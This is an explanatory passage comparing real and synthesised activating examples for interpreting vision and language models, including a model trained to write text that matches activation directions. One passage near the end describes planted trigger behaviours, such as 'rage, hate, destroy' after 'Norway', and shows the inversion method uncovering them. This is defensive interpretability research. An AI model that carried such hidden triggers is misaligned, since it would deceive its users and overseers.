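Both studies used one fairly old network, Inception V1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 human responses on 767 units from nine vision models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than Inception V1. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images, so the advantage of real examples on the photograph-choosing task isn't limited to one network.

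### Training a language model to write the examples

Searching for text that activates a unit is slow, and the result is often barely readable. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, instead trained a language model to write such text directly. The model takes a direction in another model's activation space and produces a passage that should activate that direction.

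They started with a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available language model, and trained it to write text for the original. First the copy learned from eight million pairs of directions and texts. Half the directions were activations of the original model, each paired with the text that produced it. The other half came from an SAE, each paired with one of its top-activating texts. Then came reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely:

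1. The program gives the copy a direction v by adding it to the copy's internal activations at a placeholder token.
2. The copy writes several texts.
3. The original model reads each text without v, and the program records its activation vector at every token in layer 42.
4. Each text x receives a reward based on the closest match between v and any of these vectors, less a small penalty for length.
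5. The program adjusts the copy so that it is more likely to write texts with above-average rewards.

The measure of closeness is

s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x)),

where hₜ(x) is the original model's activation vector at token t. During training, the maximum covers only the last 16 tokens. Cosine similarity depends on direction but not on length, so the training objective differs slightly from maximising activation.

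The reward has no term for fluency, but the texts are still readable, probably because the copy began as an ordinary language model and was first trained on real text. A separate language model assigned them slightly higher probability than the passages whose activations they were meant to reproduce. The copy thus resembles the image generators that restrict a search to realistic pictures, and it raises the same doubt about how much of a result comes from the unit and how much from the generator.

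De Schamphelaere and colleagues took 486 activation vectors from held-out web text and looked for other text that would reproduce them. The trained model clearly did this better than retrieval. After they subtracted the average activation vector, the best window in a corpus of 10 million tokens had a mean cosine similarity of 0.57, while a single generated text averaged 0.76 and the best of eight averaged 0.82. Two methods that search token by token reached about 0.39 and 0.40 on a smaller set, and took 82 and 280 times as much computation as generating 64 texts.

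### Identifying the concept behind a steering vector

A high similarity doesn't guarantee that a text shows what a direction represents. To test this, De Schamphelaere and colleagues used steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. These vectors are useful because we know which concept each one is supposed to represent.

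They built a vector for each of 334 concepts, such as "imperative phrases and calls to action". Each vector was the mean activation over 48 texts that express the concept minus the mean over 48 that don't. They then gave a judge, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, up to eight texts found or written for the vector. The judge had to pick the right concept from ten candidates, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

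| Texts shown to the judge | Correct from one text | Correct from eight texts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the trained model | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Found in a 10-million-token corpus | 42.8% | 61.4% |
| Labelled examples of the concept, not used to build the vector | 95.8% | 99.4% |

The researchers also tested 119 vectors for personality traits and behaviours, built in a different way. The trained model's texts again did much better than the corpus texts, scoring 83.7% against 51.3%. The judge almost never picked the target concept when shown the trained model's texts for a different vector, so it wasn't just guessing the right answer from the list.

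The generated texts did less well on concepts about code (69.5%) and mathematics (42.1%), though corpus search scored lower there too. They could also mislead the judge when the concept was about form. For the concept "structured lists", all 64 generated texts were lists, but their items were about politics, and the judge chose a concept that matched the content instead.

### Describing SAE features

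De Schamphelaere and colleagues found the opposite when they used the generated texts to describe SAE features. For each of 512 features, they gave an explainer (Claude Sonnet 5) either the 16 corpus windows that activated the feature most or the 16 strongest of 64 generated texts. They scored the descriptions by detection on 20 held-out windows of web text that activate the feature and 20 that don't. Half of the inactive windows came close to activating the feature, which makes the test harder than one with random text.

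| Examples given to the explainer | Active windows recognised | Inactive windows rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 strongest corpus windows | 71% | 91% | 0.81 |
| 16 strongest generated texts | 38% | 99% | 0.68 |
| 16 generated texts with varied wording | 40% | 98% | 0.69 |

Descriptions based on generated texts were accurate but narrow. For example, one feature activates on reports of scientific findings. Its generated texts were all close to "The analysis identified dozens of known compounds", so the explainer described a template about analyses that identify known and novel compounds. The corpus windows also covered disease genes and drug targets, and led to a broader description based on words such as "found", "revealed" and "detected". The broader description scored 0.88 and the narrow one 0.62, even though the strongest generated text activated the feature more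 than any corpus window.

The narrow descriptions matched fewer active windows in all four activation bands, including the highest, where the difference was 29 percentage points. Their failures were therefore not limited to weak activations, which descriptions based on the top of the range often miss. Both sets of examples came from the top of their own rankings, so this isn't another comparison between strong examples and a spread sample.

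De Schamphelaere and colleagues think the generated texts lack variety. They measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set contains. For a set of eight, it ranges from 1 if all the texts are identical to 8 if they are completely different. On average, eight generated texts scored 2.2 and eight corpus windows scored 2.9. The low variety is understandable, because training rewards the text that best matches the direction and gives no reward for finding a second kind of text.

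Low variety may not be the whole explanation, though. Choosing a more varied 16 from the 64 generated texts hardly helped, but that could be because all 64 show the same kind of case. The corpus windows were also longer, giving the explainer about 1,020 tokens per feature, compared with about 545 from the generated texts. The explainer refused to describe 56 features when given generated texts and six when given corpus windows. Counting those refusals as chance performance would widen the gap slightly.

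The narrow descriptions might still be more useful for some purposes. If the rates in the table held in a search where one window in 1,000 activates the feature, a window flagged with the narrow description would be about three times as likely to activate it as one flagged with the corpus-based description. However, we would miss most of the windows that activate the feature.

### Does the corpus contain good examples?

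Corpus search did badly on steering vectors and well on SAE features, probably partly because the SAE had learned its features from the same web text that supplied the examples, so the corpus contained plenty of good examples of common features. For about seven features in ten, the strongest corpus window activated the feature more than the best of eight generated texts did. The generated texts did worst on rare features. Among the rarest quarter, the best of eight activated the feature only 62% of the time, compared with about 97% or 98% in the other quarters.

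The result for images was nearly the opposite. Borowski and colleagues report that synthetic images activated their channels about ten times as strongly as photographs did. When they stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the synthetic images showed hardly anything meaningful. A written example therefore needn't exaggerate a real one, as a synthetic image usually does.

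Steering vectors come from texts chosen to express a particular concept, and ordinary web pages may contain few close matches. The labelled examples in the concept test were also real texts, and the judge did better with them than with anything the trained model wrote. Real examples of the concepts could therefore explain the vectors very well, but corpus search didn't return them.

Texts that matched the specific concept were either missing from the corpus or ranked too low by the search. Low ranking is quite plausible, because vectors for concepts in the same genre had a median cosine similarity of 0.73. Suppose, as a simplification, that each vector combines a genre part that they all share with a perpendicular part of its own. For two unit vectors to have a similarity of 0.73, the shared part must have length √0.73 ≈ 0.85 and the individual part √0.27 ≈ 0.52. A text that matches only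 the genre would then have a similarity of 0.85 to the vector, compared with 0.52 for a text that matches only the concept. The search would therefore return many texts of the right genre, which wouldn't help the judge choose among the ten candidates, because they all belonged to that genre.

A larger corpus would improve retrieval, but perhaps slowly. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues reproduced activations from web text, each doubling of the corpus raised the best similarity by about 0.025. If that continued, retrieval would need about 1.7 billion tokens to match one generated text on average, and about 10 billion to match the best of eight. They searched only up to 10 million tokens and don't make this extrapolation.

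The comparison also gives the trained model an advantage, because the SAE texts it first learned from were top-activating examples from a search of a billion tokens, 100 times the size of the corpus it was compared with. The researchers chose 10 million tokens for that corpus because the model saw roughly that many activations in training. That is a reasonable way to match them, but some of the model's success may come from the larger search.

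The corpus also matters in other languages and subjects. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 21 collections unlike the English web text used in training. In nearly every case, corpus search could use 10 million tokens of the same kind of text as the target. The trained model came closer to the target activations in 12 collections, corpus search came closer in seven, and the result was unclear in two. Corpus search did much better on Lean and Isabelle, two languages for writing proofs that a computer can check. The exact target passage also appeared elsewhere in the corpus for 31% and 38% of those targets, respectively. Copies don't fully explain why corpus search did better, because it also did better on Hindi and Thai, where copies were rare.

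### Do the test inputs resemble the real examples?

Real examples also do better when the test inputs come from the same source as the examples.

| Task | Source of the test inputs | Real examples | Synthesised examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the activating photograph | The same photographs as the real examples | 92% | 82% |
| Detect whether text activates a feature | Similar web text | 0.81 | 0.68 |
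| Choose between covered copies | Similar photographs, altered | 66–67% | 68% |
| Identify a steering concept | None, only a list of concepts | 61.4% | 95.8% |

The pattern may be partly a coincidence, since there are only four tasks and they differ in many ways. But it makes sense, because a set of top web texts shows both what activates a unit and what web text is like, and both help to predict which other web texts will activate it. Suppose a feature responds to any announcement of a discovery, but most such announcements on the web are about genes. A description that mentions genes will predict well which other web texts activate the feature, even if the feature responds just as strongly to the discovery of a shipwreck.

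De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that testing on corpus windows favours descriptions based on corpus examples. They didn't run the reverse test, with generated activating texts, which would have the opposite bias. A better design would use both tests and add a third source, such as transcripts of conversations. If corpus-based descriptions still matched more of the activating texts from that source, we could be more confident that they describe the unit rather than patterns specific to web text.

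Synthetic images have a different problem, in that they may not show how a unit behaves on natural images. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that activation maximisation produced arbitrary pictures unrelated to the units' behaviour on natural images. They also found that unaltered networks process synthetic images very differently from natural ones. If different calculations make a unit respond to synthetic images and to photographs, a synthetic image can show a real cause of activation but tell us little about the unit's response to photographs.

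### When to use each

Real examples are better for predicting what a unit will do on ordinary inputs. They come from those inputs, no one has to choose a penalty or a generator, and they led to better predictions in both tests designed around such inputs. They also take less computing time to collect for a whole network. Scanning the 10-million-token corpus for 512 directions took a little under an hour on one graphics processor. Generating 64 texts for every feature in the 131,000-feature SAE would take about 120 hours at the reported speed, excluding the training of the model that writes them.

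Synthesis works better for directions that ordinary data rarely activates. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small additions to the language model that made it produce particular words after a trigger. One addition, for example, made it produce "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". Each addition writes a direction into the model's activations. When the trained model was given only this direction, 85% of its texts contained at least one of the hidden words, compared with 2% of the top passages from corpus search. For both methods, the researchers tried the direction and its opposite and kept whichever gave the better result, so these figures are upper bounds.

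Corpus size can't be the main problem here, because words such as "rage" and "hate" must occur many times in the 320 million tokens searched. Searching 16 times as much text didn't increase the share of top passages that named a hidden word. The corpus passages even matched the direction slightly better than the generated texts did, with a mean best cosine similarity of 0.088 against 0.066. The generated texts matched it no better than the closest corpus text matches a random direction.

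The trained model seems to have learned something about how directions relate to words that its score doesn't measure. This makes the model more useful but weakens one of the main arguments for the method. De Schamphelaere and colleagues stress that anyone can check a generated text by running the original model on it. That check measures how closely the text matches the direction, but in this case the text was informative for some other reason.

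Another example shows the same gap. The researchers gave the trained model an activation from an unfinished sentence about the capital of the largest island nation, without the country's name. Seven of its eight texts mentioned Indonesia, but the similarity to the activation was highest at the final word "at" and close to zero at "Indonesia". To test whether the country's name contributed to the high similarity at "at", we could replace it with "Japan" and run the model again, as we would with a word in a retrieved example.

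There is only weak evidence that using both real and synthetic examples helps people. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, five photographs and four synthetic images together worked no better than nine of either kind. On two channels, Borowski and colleagues' participants scored four out of ten with one kind of image and nine out of ten with the other. These differences suggest starting with real examples and synthesising some only when the real ones have no clear pattern.
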